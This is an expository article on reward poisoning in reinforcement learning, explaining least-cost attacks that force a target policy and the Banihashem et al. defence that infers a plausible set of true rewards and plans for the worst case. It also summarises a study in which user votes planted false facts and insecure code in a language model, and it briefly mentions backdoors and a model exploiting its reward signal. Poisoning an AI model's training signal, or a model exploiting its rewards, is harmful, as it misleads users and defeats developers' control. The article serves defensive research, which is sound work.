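# Robust policies against reward poisoning: planning on altered rewards with a guaranteed return under the true ones

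## Planning from rewards that someone may have altered

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In a reward poisoning attack, someone changes the rewards before the agent uses them, usually so that the behaviour the attacker wants earns the most. The better the agent then optimises the altered rewards, the more reliably it does what the attacker wants.

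Most research on reward poisoning concerns how to carry out attacks. A smaller body of work studies whether an agent that receives only the altered rewards can still choose behaviour with a guaranteed minimum return under the original ones. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) gives the most fully developed answer. The journal version (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) has the same title and method but drops some of the preprint's theorems and adds others.

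### Markov decision processes and scores

The usual model of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain environment is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$, together with:

- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$;
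- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward loses value for every step of delay;
- a distribution $\sigma$ over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for acting. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a stochastic policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a|s)$. An agent that knows its rewards never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. It may need to randomise if it has to hedge between several reward functions that might be the true one.

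The score of a policy is its expected discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$:

$$\rho^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the steps add up to one, so the score is a weighted average of rewards, on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

### Occupancy measures

There is another way to compute the score, and the defence depends on it. For each state-action pair, add up the weights of all the steps at which the agent is in that state and takes that action, and take the expectation. The result, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the policy's occupancy measure: the discounted share of time that it spends on the pair. The shares sum to one, and the score is their dot product with the rewards,

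$$\rho^\pi = \langle \psi^\pi, R\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\psi^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

An example environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2, and $\gamma = 1/2$, so the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, staying in state 2 gives 3, and switching gives 0. The table shows the occupancy measures of three policies. One goes to state 2 and stays there, another goes to state 1 and stays there, and the mixed policy always stays in state 2, but in state 1 it stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3.

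| State and action | Reward | Head for 2 | Head for 1 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, switch | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2, stay | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 2, switch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score | | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.125 |

Under the policy in the "Head for 2" column, the agent is in state 1 only if it starts there, which happens half the time, and only for the first step, which has weight 1/2. Switching in state 1 therefore has weight 0.25 and staying in state 2 has the remaining 0.75, so the score is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Adding up the rewards over time gives the same score. A start in state 1 yields 0 and then 3 at every later step, for a weighted average of 1.5, while a start in state 2 yields 3 at every step, and the mean of 1.5 and 3 is 2.25.

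Not every list of shares is achievable. An agent can't spend all its time in state 2 if it sometimes starts in state 1. The achievable occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative vectors $\psi$ that satisfy one equation per state, the Bellman flow constraints:

$$\sum_a \psi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,\psi(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time spent in $s$. On the right, the first term is the share from starting in $s$, and the second is the discounted share that arrives from any state, including $s$ itself. For state 2 under the mixed policy, the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.625) = 0.625, which matches the table.

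Going back from an occupancy measure to a policy takes one division per pair:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\psi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')}.$$

In the mixed column, dividing 0.25 by (0.25 + 0.125) gives the 2/3 chance of staying in state 1. The 2021 preprint credits the theorem behind this match to *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008), which studies the related problem of doing at least as well as an expert when the true rewards are unknown. The division is defined only if the agent spends some time in every state. Banihashem and colleagues assume that this is true under every policy. It is true in the example because the agent may start in either state.

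The score is a complicated function of the action probabilities, because changing the policy in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others, but it is a weighted sum of the entries of $\psi$. The flow constraints are also linear in $\psi$, so finding the best policy is a linear program: maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Fast standard software exists for such problems. A designer can add a further guarantee as an extra constraint, provided that it is also linear in $\psi$.

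### Who can change the rewards

Attacks on reinforcement learning can happen at test time or at training time. A test-time attack feeds misleading inputs to a trained agent without changing its policy, so the agent takes an action suited to a situation it is not in. A training-time attack changes the policy itself by corrupting what the agent learns or plans from. Reward poisoning is a training-time attack, and its effect can last long after the attacker has gone. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists work on other training-time attacks, in which the attacker replaces the agent's actions before they take effect, alters the transition dynamics, or tampers with a stored batch of data.

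Anyone who can write to the source of the rewards can poison them. That source may be a file of logged data or a simulator from an outside supplier. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives training on an untrusted simulator as a practical instance and notes that tampering there could plant a hidden backdoor in the agent. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), on the control of wireless networks, models an attacker who waits until the controller is doing well and then flips the sign of its rewards or shrinks them, so that good actions look harmful. Sensors can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

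User feedback is probably the most exposed source. Developers often collect it from anonymous people, and *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) points out that a malicious actor could create fake accounts or take over real ones, and that false answers are hard to spot because preferences are subjective. Some companies now turn such feedback into rewards quickly. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the coding-tool company Cursor described in March 2026 how it rewards its model based on signals such as whether users keep a suggested edit or send a dissatisfied follow-up message. The company tests each new version for regressions and can ship one as often as every five hours. Cursor warns that the model can learn to exploit the way the company converts data into rewards. A hostile user could presumably exploit it too.

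*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one such user could achieve against a language model with 7 billion parameters. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote answers up or down, while the model wrote every answer. The attacker asked the model to flip a coin and reply with a true sentence on heads and a false one on tails, then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. One of the false claims concerned an invented animal, the "wag". The training set had 2,000 examples, 90% of them ordinary feedback. Training raised the rate at which the model picked the false statement about wags over the true one from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompts. The model's results on a general knowledge test barely changed.

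The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so diluting them with clean examples had limited benefit. With fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts and false news rarely appeared in these answers until half of a 10,000-example set was poisoned, and even then they appeared in only 16%. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues used open-weight models, so the safeguards of commercial providers remain untested. Their training method also adjusts the model directly on the votes, so it only loosely resembles the Markov decision process, where the attacker edits a table of rewards and the agent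 plans from that table. In both cases, though, the model or agent is vulnerable because it has no independent way to check the signal.

### The defender's problem

The attacker replaces the true rewards $R$ with poisoned rewards $\hat R$ and changes nothing else. The defender (the agent, or whoever designs it) knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor, starting distribution and all of $\hat R$. From these it must choose a policy $\pi$, which is judged by its score under the true rewards, $\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle$. The defender cannot compute this score.

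A naive agent maximises $\langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle$ instead. Suppose that in the two-state environment an attacker wants the agent to head for state 1, and raises the reward for staying there from 1 to 7. Heading for state 1 now appears to score 5.25, more than any other policy. Its true score is only 0.75, while another policy would have scored 2.25. If the true reward for staying in state 1 had been −1,000, the attacker could also have changed it to 7. The agent would have received the same table and made the same choice, and its true score would have been −750. The true score has no lower limit, which is why Banihashem and colleagues say an undefended agent can do arbitrarily badly.

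A less contrived example is a chain of four states in which the agent tries to move left or right and succeeds 90% of the time. Under the poisoned rewards, the attacker's policy scores 0.11 and the policy that is best under the true rewards scores −0.03. Under the true rewards, the attacker's policy scores −0.42 and the best policy scores 0.34. An agent that trusts the poisoned rewards would therefore pick the wrong policy and expect a modest gain from it.

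Everitt and colleagues proved that even a very cautious agent can't protect itself without making assumptions about the attacker. In their version of the problem, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state, and a policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. If every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

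The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match, so that the agent observes the same rewards and behaves identically in both. If over $t$ steps the agent collects a true total of $G$ in the original world, where the best policy would collect $M$ and the worst $m$, then in the mirror world it collects $t-G$ and the best policy would collect $t-m$. Its regret is therefore $M-G$ in the original world and $G-m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least half of $M-m$, which is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the original world to make $M-m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

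For the house robot, avoiding the shower is therefore no safer than standing in it. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one and the shower reward genuine. When rewards have no upper or lower limit, as in the setting of Banihashem and colleagues, an agent that doesn't know which rewards are corrupt has no guaranteed minimum score.

So a defence has to assume some relation between $\hat R$ and $R$, and researchers have mostly used two kinds of assumption. One is that the corruption is bounded. Everitt and colleagues suppose that only a limited number of states give false rewards, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker who can change the rewards only by a limited total amount. This assumption doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so it also covers vandals and broken sensors, but it fails against an attacker with enough access to rewrite all the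 rewards.

The other kind of assumption is that the attacker has a specific policy to promote and makes the smallest change to the rewards that will promote it. This assumption fails for a careless or merely destructive attacker, but it sets no limit on the size of the attack. It also makes $\hat R$ informative, because an attacker who changes no more than necessary preserves much of the original reward function. Banihashem and colleagues call this assumption fairly natural for a strategic attacker, and their defence depends on it.

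## How a least-cost attack changes the rewards, and what the result reveals

An attacker who wants to change the rewards as little as possible solves an optimisation problem. The defender sees only the solution, the table of poisoned rewards. But a defender who knows what kind of problem the attacker solved can work backwards from the table to all the true rewards that could have led to it. In small cases this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

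### The attacker's problem

Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole Markov decision process, including the true rewards $R$. The attacker has a deterministic target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and wants it to beat every other deterministic policy by at least some amount $\epsilon > 0$, the attack margin. The poisoned rewards $\hat R$ solve

$$\min_{R'}\ \|R'-R\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\psi^{\pi_\dagger},R'\rangle\ \ge\ \langle\psi^{\pi},R'\rangle+\epsilon\quad\text{for every deterministic }\pi\neq\pi_\dagger .$$

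The cost of an attack is the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards, i.e. the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One large change therefore costs more than several small ones with the same total: changing one reward by 4 costs 4, while changing four rewards by 1 each costs 2. An attacker who measured cost differently would change the rewards in a different pattern.

Both sides of the constraint are scores under the altered rewards $\hat R$. Stochastic policies need no separate constraints, because the occupancy measure of a stochastic policy is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies. A stochastic policy therefore can't score higher than the best deterministic one, and the target is the only optimal policy under $\hat R$.

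The margin is needed partly because there would be no least-cost attack if the target only had to come out strictly ahead. Whatever lead the attacker chose, half that lead would take a smaller change to the rewards. A larger margin also helps the attacker when the agent is still learning. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) bounds how often an agent that maximises its undiscounted average reward departs from the target while it learns, and the margin appears in the denominator of that bound.

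*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) described nearly the same attack earlier. The victim has a log of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and plans using these estimates. The attacker changes only the rewards in the log.

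The smallest example has two states, A and B, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying gives a reward of 1, and moving to the other state gives 0. The attacker wants the agent to keep moving. With a margin of 1, the least-cost attack swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, for a cost of 2.

In larger problems, the changes can be tiny compared with the rewards. Ma and colleagues diverted a simulated vehicle to a different destination by editing 400 logged rewards. The vector of changes had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards. A defender who only looked for implausible values would probably have missed the changes.

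### Why neighbour policies are enough

Written out in full, the attacker's problem has one constraint for each deterministic policy other than the target. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, that makes $|A|^{|S|}-1$ constraints. A chain of 100 states with two actions would have about $10^{30}$, far too many to solve the problem in this form.

The attacker can ignore nearly all of these. A neighbour policy, written $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$, takes a different action $a$ in one state $s$ and otherwise copies the target. There are only $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, or 100 in the chain, and if the target beats each of them by $\epsilon$, it beats every other deterministic policy by $\epsilon$. Rakhsha and colleagues first proved this for average rewards. Later that year, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the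 proof to discounted rewards, the case that matters here. Using only the neighbour constraints, Banihashem and colleagues computed the attack on a 100-state chain in 0.13 seconds on a laptop.

The proof uses Q-values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ there and follows $\pi$ from then on. For any two deterministic policies, a standard identity expresses the difference between their scores in terms of the Q-values of one and the movements of the other:

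$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi'}=\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big),$$

where $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$. If the two policies are neighbours, they agree in every state but one, so all the other terms vanish:

$$\rho^{\pi}-\rho^{\pi\{s;a\}}=\mu^{\pi\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the target beats all its neighbours. By the second equation, the target's action in every state then has a higher Q-value than any alternative. Putting these Q-values into the first equation, with the target as $\pi$, gives a positive difference for every other deterministic policy, so the target is the only optimal one.

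This makes the target score higher than every other policy, but the attacker needs it to lead by at least $\epsilon$. If a policy differs from the target in several states, the first equation, written with that policy's Q-values, guarantees that switching to the target's action in at least one of those states would raise its score. Repeating such switches leads to a policy that differs from the target in only one state. That policy is a neighbour of the target, so it trails by at least $\epsilon$, and the original policy scored lower still.

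### Why the agent must visit every state

The factor $\mu^{\pi\{s;a\}}(s)$ is zero if the agent never reaches $s$. The target and its neighbour differ only at $s$, so they then have the same score whatever the rewards are. No attacker can create a gap of $\epsilon$ between their scores, so the problem has no solution.

This is the main reason for assuming that every policy spends some time in every state, a property known as ergodicity. The assumption is plausible if actions sometimes fail and send the agent to a random state.

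Given ergodicity, any deterministic policy can be a target. A crude way to show this is to leave the rewards of the target's own actions alone and to lower the reward of each other pair $(s,a)$ by

$$\frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}$$

wherever this number is positive. Only one neighbour ever takes action $a$ in state $s$, and it spends a share $\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$ of its time doing so. The cut therefore lowers that neighbour's score by exactly enough to put it $\epsilon$ behind, and it affects neither the target nor the other neighbours. Rakhsha and colleagues used this attack to put an upper limit on the cost of the best one.

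The division also means that the attack needs larger reward changes for rarely visited states. If a neighbour spends 1% of its time in the state where it deviates, a margin of 0.1 in score requires a difference of 10 in Q-values.

Ma and colleagues avoided this difficulty by applying their margin directly to the Q-values in each state. Their attack is always possible, even in states that the agent never reaches. If the attacker sets the reward to $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ for the target policy's action in every state and to $-\gamma\epsilon$ for any other action, the Q-values are $\epsilon$ and 0, respectively. The later papers on defence compare scores instead, so they require ergodicity.

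### Environments that resist poisoning

The attacker can target any policy only because it can set each reward separately and to any value. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues worked out what happens without that freedom in linear Markov decision processes. In these, every state-action pair has a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and its reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of them, $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$, with weights $\theta_h$ that may differ between steps. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

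Their setting also differs from planning on a fixed table in that the agent learns over $T$ episodes of fixed length, while the attacker alters rewards as they arrive and incurs a cost for each alteration. The agent can use any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. An environment counts as attackable for a given target if the attacker can make every such agent follow the target in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$.

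To find out whether this is possible, one looks for new reward weights that make a gap $\epsilon$ as large as possible under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, at every step, the Q-value of the target's action exceeds that of every other action by at least $\epsilon$.
- The target's actions in those states keep their true rewards.
- The weights for each step have a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt d$.

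This is a convex program, so standard software can solve it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that the environment is attackable if and only if the largest achievable gap is above zero.

The second condition limits how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. Once a learner has adopted the target policy, it takes that policy's actions in almost every episode, so altering their rewards would add the same amount to the total each time. If those rewards are left unchanged, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and a no-regret learner deviates less and less often.

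A simple environment that resists poisoning is a machine with a dial set to 1, 2 or 3, where the reward is a straight-line function of the setting. Setting 3 is best if the line slopes up, setting 1 is best if it slopes down, and all three are equal if it's flat. An attacker who wants the agent to choose setting 2 can't make it better than both of the others, so the largest gap is zero.

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the rewards form an ordinary table and this geometric obstacle disappears, but the limit on reward size can still stop an attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention a two-step example from earlier work, with an ordinary table, where the largest gap is −0.1.

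They also tested the condition on three standard control tasks: a running robot, a car in a valley and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so they first trained a model to represent each task in linear form. The representation varied between training runs, and the program's classification varied with it, so they collected 100 representations of each task that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. With up to 20,000 episodes per attack, the attacker achieved the intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of the representations classed as attackable and failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust.

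The predictions are accurate, but they concern the learned representation and carry no guarantee for the underlying task. Whether an environment is judged robust changes when the model is retrained, so the judgment is of little use to a defender. In the setting of Banihashem and colleagues, where the rewards are a table with unbounded entries, no environment is robust in this sense.

### A one-state example

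The smallest interesting case has a single state, so a deterministic policy is just a choice of action, and its score is the reward for that action. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with seven actions, $a_1$ to $a_7$. The true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are 10, 3 and 9, and the other four actions have rewards below 7. The attacker wants the agent to choose $a_4$ and uses a margin of 1.

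Suppose the attacker raises the reward of $a_4$ to some number $t$. The rewards of $a_1$ and $a_7$ then have to come down to $t-1$, and there is no point in cutting them further. The sum of the squared changes is

$$(t-3)^2+(t-1-10)^2+(t-1-9)^2=(t-3)^2+(t-11)^2+(t-10)^2 .$$

The number with the smallest total squared distance to 3, 11 and 10 is their mean, 8. The attacker therefore raises the reward of $a_4$ to 8 and lowers the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_7$ to 7. The remaining actions already have rewards below 7, so the attacker does not change them.

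| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| $a_4$ | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| $a_7$ | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Others | below 7 | the same | 0 |

The cost is $\sqrt{9+25+4}$, or about 6.2. The crude attack, which leaves the target's reward at 3, would have to cut both $a_1$ and $a_7$ to 2, at a cost of at least 10.6. Raising the target's reward lowers the cost because both rivals then need smaller cuts.

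An agent that trusts the poisoned rewards picks $a_4$, expects 8 and gets 3.

### Running the attack backwards

The defender sees poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7, plus four smaller numbers, and knows that an attacker with a margin of 1 may have produced them by making the smallest possible change, in Euclidean distance, to the true rewards. To work out what the true rewards could have been, the defender needs the conditions that a solution of the attacker's problem satisfies. For constrained optimisation problems, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

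It helps to have a symbol for the difference between the occupancy measures of a neighbour and the target:

$$d_{s,a}=\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}.$$

The requirement that the neighbour trail by at least $\epsilon$ is then $\langle d_{s,a},R'\rangle\le-\epsilon$. Minimising half the squared distance gives the same answer as minimising the distance and has a simpler derivative, so the attacker's problem becomes

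$$\min_{R'}\ \tfrac12\|R'-R\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d_{s,a},R'\rangle+\epsilon\le 0\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a\ne\pi_\dagger(s).$$

Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda_{s,a}$, which measures how hard that constraint pushes the solution away from the true rewards. The rewards $\hat R$ solve the problem exactly when there are multipliers such that:

- the pushes account for the whole displacement, $\hat R-R+\sum\lambda_{s,a}\,d_{s,a}=0$;
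- every constraint holds at $\hat R$;
- no multiplier is negative, since a constraint can push in only one direction;
- a multiplier is zero unless its constraint holds with equality, $\lambda_{s,a}\,(\langle d_{s,a},\hat R\rangle+\epsilon)=0$.

By the last condition, a neighbour that trails by more than the margin has played no part in the attack. The only multipliers that can be positive belong to the tied pairs, the state-action pairs whose neighbours trail the target by exactly $\epsilon$ under the poisoned rewards. The defender can find these pairs, because both scores depend only on things the defender knows. (Banihashem and colleagues treat gaps within $10^{-4}$ of the margin as equal to it, because their solver is accurate only to about $10^{-5}$.) Rearranging the first condition gives the true rewards:

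$$R=\hat R+\sum_{\text{tied }(s,a)}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0 .$$

Conversely, any rewards $R$ of this form, with any non-negative numbers $\alpha_{s,a}$, would have led the attacker to the same $\hat R$, because the problem is convex and its constraints are linear.

Geometrically, the rewards that would satisfy the attacker form a region with flat walls, and the attacker moves from $R$ to the nearest point in this region. The shortest path to a flat wall is perpendicular to it. The defender therefore knows from the altered rewards that $R$ lies straight out from the wall at that point, or somewhere between the perpendiculars to the adjoining walls if the point is in a corner. The defender does not know how far away $R$ is.

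In the one-state example, occupancy measures are just the probabilities of the actions. The tied pairs are $a_1$ and $a_7$, which both trail $a_4$ by exactly 1. The difference for $a_1$ has a 1 in the place of $a_1$ and a −1 in the place of $a_4$, and the one for $a_7$ is similar. So the true rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ must be

$$\big(7+\alpha_1,\ \ 8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7,\ \ 7+\alpha_7\big)$$

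for some non-negative $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_7$. Setting them to 3 and 2 gives back 10, 3 and 9. The defender has no way of knowing that these are the right multipliers, but has gone from seven unknown rewards to two unknown numbers.

### An example in which actions have consequences

With more than one state, a least-cost attack also exploits how actions move the agent between states. In the two-state environment, the attacker who wanted the agent to head for state 1 raised the reward for staying there from 1 to 7, at a cost of 6. The target policy then scores 5.25, and its closest rival, the neighbour that stays wherever it starts, scores 5, which leaves a margin of 0.25.

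The cheapest attack with the same margin looks quite different. The table compares the target with the neighbour that always stays.

| State and action | True reward | Target's share | Neighbour's share | Difference | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 1, switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, switch | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |

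Under the true rewards the neighbour scores 2 and the target 0.75. To put the neighbour 0.25 behind the target, the attacker has to reduce its lead of 1.25 by 1.5. The smallest change that does this moves the rewards against the "Difference" column. Subtracting that column once reduces the lead by the column's squared length, 0.375, so the attacker subtracts it 1.5/0.375 = 4 times, which gives the last column of the table. The cost is $\sqrt6$, about 2.4. The target now scores 1.75 and the neighbour 1.5. The target's other neighbour, which always switches, is further behind, so it doesn't affect the attack.

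The attacker adds a bonus for leaving state 2 and for staying in state 1, because the target policy takes both actions. A defender who sees the last column can reverse the calculation. The true rewards must equal the poisoned rewards plus some multiple of the differences, and adding 4 times the differences restores the true values of 1, 0, 3 and 0.

This inference fails against the attacker who raised one reward to 7. There the same neighbour is tied, so the defender would consider only true rewards of the form $(7-0.25\alpha,\ 0,\ 3+0.5\alpha,\ -0.25\alpha)$, and no value of $\alpha$ gives the actual rewards. The inference is exact for an attacker who minimises the Euclidean cost, but it can exclude the true rewards if the attacker minimised something else or did not minimise at all.

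### The plausible set

The plausible set contains all the true reward functions that the assumed attack would have turned into the poisoned rewards. Under Euclidean cost, the formula above completely describes this set, which is a cone with its tip at $\hat R$ and one edge for each tied pair. The set includes the tip because an attacker changes nothing when the target already leads by the margin.

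Some features of the true rewards are the same throughout the cone. The target's neighbour $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the only one that ever uses the pair $(s,a)$, so the difference $d_{s,a}$ affects that pair and the target's own pairs and nothing else. Three things follow for the defender:

- If an action is neither the target's choice nor part of a tied pair, its poisoned reward is its true reward.
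- The true reward of a tied pair is at least as high as its poisoned reward, so the attacker has never made a rejected action look better than it is.
- The true rewards have the same sum as the poisoned ones, because each occupancy measure sums to one and the entries of $d_{s,a}$ therefore sum to zero.

All three are easy to check in the examples. In the two-state environment, for instance, both sets of rewards add up to 4.

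But the cone is unbounded because the multipliers can be arbitrarily large, and some of the true rewards they imply are extreme. The table lists a few members of the plausible set in the one-state example, where the four remaining rewards are the same in every member.

| $\alpha_1$ | $\alpha_7$ | True reward of $a_1$ | True reward of $a_4$ | True reward of $a_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
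| 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | −2 | 17 |
| 500 | 500 | 507 | −992 | 507 |

An attacker with a margin of 1 would have changed the rewards in any of these rows to 7, 8 and 7. The defender has no reason to prefer one row to another without prior knowledge of the rewards, which this method doesn't use.

A policy's worst-case score is its lowest score over the plausible set. The target always picks $a_4$ and scores $8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7$, which has no lower limit, so its worst-case score is minus infinity. Always picking $a_1$ scores $7+\alpha_1$, which is never less than 7. Although $a_4$ looks best, it is the only one of the seven actions whose score has no lower limit. The defence policy mixes $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ to get a worst-case score slightly above 7.

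For other environments, the score of a policy $\pi$ under a plausible reward function is

$$\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle=\langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle+\sum_{\text{tied }(s,a)}\alpha_{s,a}\,\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle .$$

If $\langle d_{s,a},\psi^{\pi_\dagger}\rangle$ is negative for some tied pair, the target's true score falls without limit as that pair's multiplier grows. In the two-state environment, the product is −0.25 and the target's true score is $1.75-0.25\alpha$. The product is negative for every tied pair whenever actions don't affect the next state, because the neighbour then visits each state as often as the target does and only collects a different reward in one of them.

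Banihashem and colleagues write in their preprint that the target's worst-case score can in general be arbitrarily low. There are exceptions. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment instead begins in state 1 with probability 0.9, and the target is to stay in both states. The poisoned rewards are 2 for staying in either state and 0 for switching, and the margin is 0.1. The only tied neighbour is the one that switches out of state 2. It spends less time than the target in state 2 and more time staying in state 1, where the target already spends 90% of its time.

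The true rewards are therefore $2+0.05\alpha$ for staying in state 1, $2-0.1\alpha$ for staying in state 2, $0.05\alpha$ for switching out of state 2, and 0 for switching out of state 1. The target's true score is $2+0.035\alpha$, which is never below its poisoned score of 2. With $\alpha=20$, for example, the true rewards for staying are 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the target earns 2.7, so the attacker has made it look worse than it is. The agent would still do better to leave state 2, but following the target doesn't expose it to unlimited losses.

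### Reading the margin off the poisoned rewards

So far the defender has needed the attack margin to identify the tied pairs. If the attacker changed anything at all, however, the margin is visible in the poisoned rewards. The defender computes the target's lead over each neighbour under $\hat R$ and takes the smallest:

$$\hat\epsilon=\min_{s,\,a\ne\pi_\dagger(s)}\big(\hat\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger}-\hat\rho^{\,\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}\big).$$

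Here $\hat\rho$ denotes a score under the poisoned rewards. These rewards reveal the target policy, because it is the only optimal policy under them.

The smallest lead, $\hat\epsilon$, can't be below the margin $\epsilon$, because then the attack would have failed. If it were above the margin, no neighbour would trail by exactly $\epsilon$, so there would be no tied pairs and the sum in the formula for $R$ would be empty. Then $R=\hat R$, which means the attacker changed nothing. Hence, if the rewards did change, $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon$.

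A least-cost attack creates no larger lead than necessary. An attacker with a larger lead could change the rewards less, by moving each one slightly back towards its true value, and still keep the required lead.

In the one-state example, the smallest lead is 8 − 7 = 1, and in the two-state environment it is 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25. Both match the margins that the attackers used. Reading the margin from the smallest lead assumes that the attacker changed something. Every table with a unique best policy has a smallest lead, even if nobody has altered it, so a defender who finds a lead of 1 can't tell from the table whether an attacker put it there.

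## Computing the policy with the best worst-case return

The defender must choose one policy without knowing which rewards in the plausible set are the true ones. Banihashem and colleagues choose the policy with the highest worst-case score over the set, which the defender can find by solving a single linear program. We assume for now that the defender knows the attack margin $\epsilon$ and that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible in Euclidean distance.

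### The max-min problem

The defender wants to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \langle\psi^{\pi},R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi_\dagger,\epsilon),$$

where $\mathcal A(R,\pi_\dagger,\epsilon)$ stands for the table that a least-cost attack with target $\pi_\dagger$ and margin $\epsilon$ makes out of the rewards $R$. The constraint keeps $R$ inside the plausible set. The inner minimum is the worst-case score of a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which it is highest.

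One can think of the problem as a game in which the defender announces a policy and an opponent then picks the least favourable rewards from the plausible set. The opponent knows the policy's probabilities but not which actions the agent will draw, so randomising can help the defender. The opponent is hypothetical, since the true rewards existed before the attack, but the agent's score under any plausible reward function, including the true one, is at least as high as its score against this opponent.

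Planning for the worst case is an old idea in research on uncertain rewards. Banihashem and colleagues note that this research typically takes the set of possible rewards as given. Here the defender has to derive the set from the poisoned rewards.

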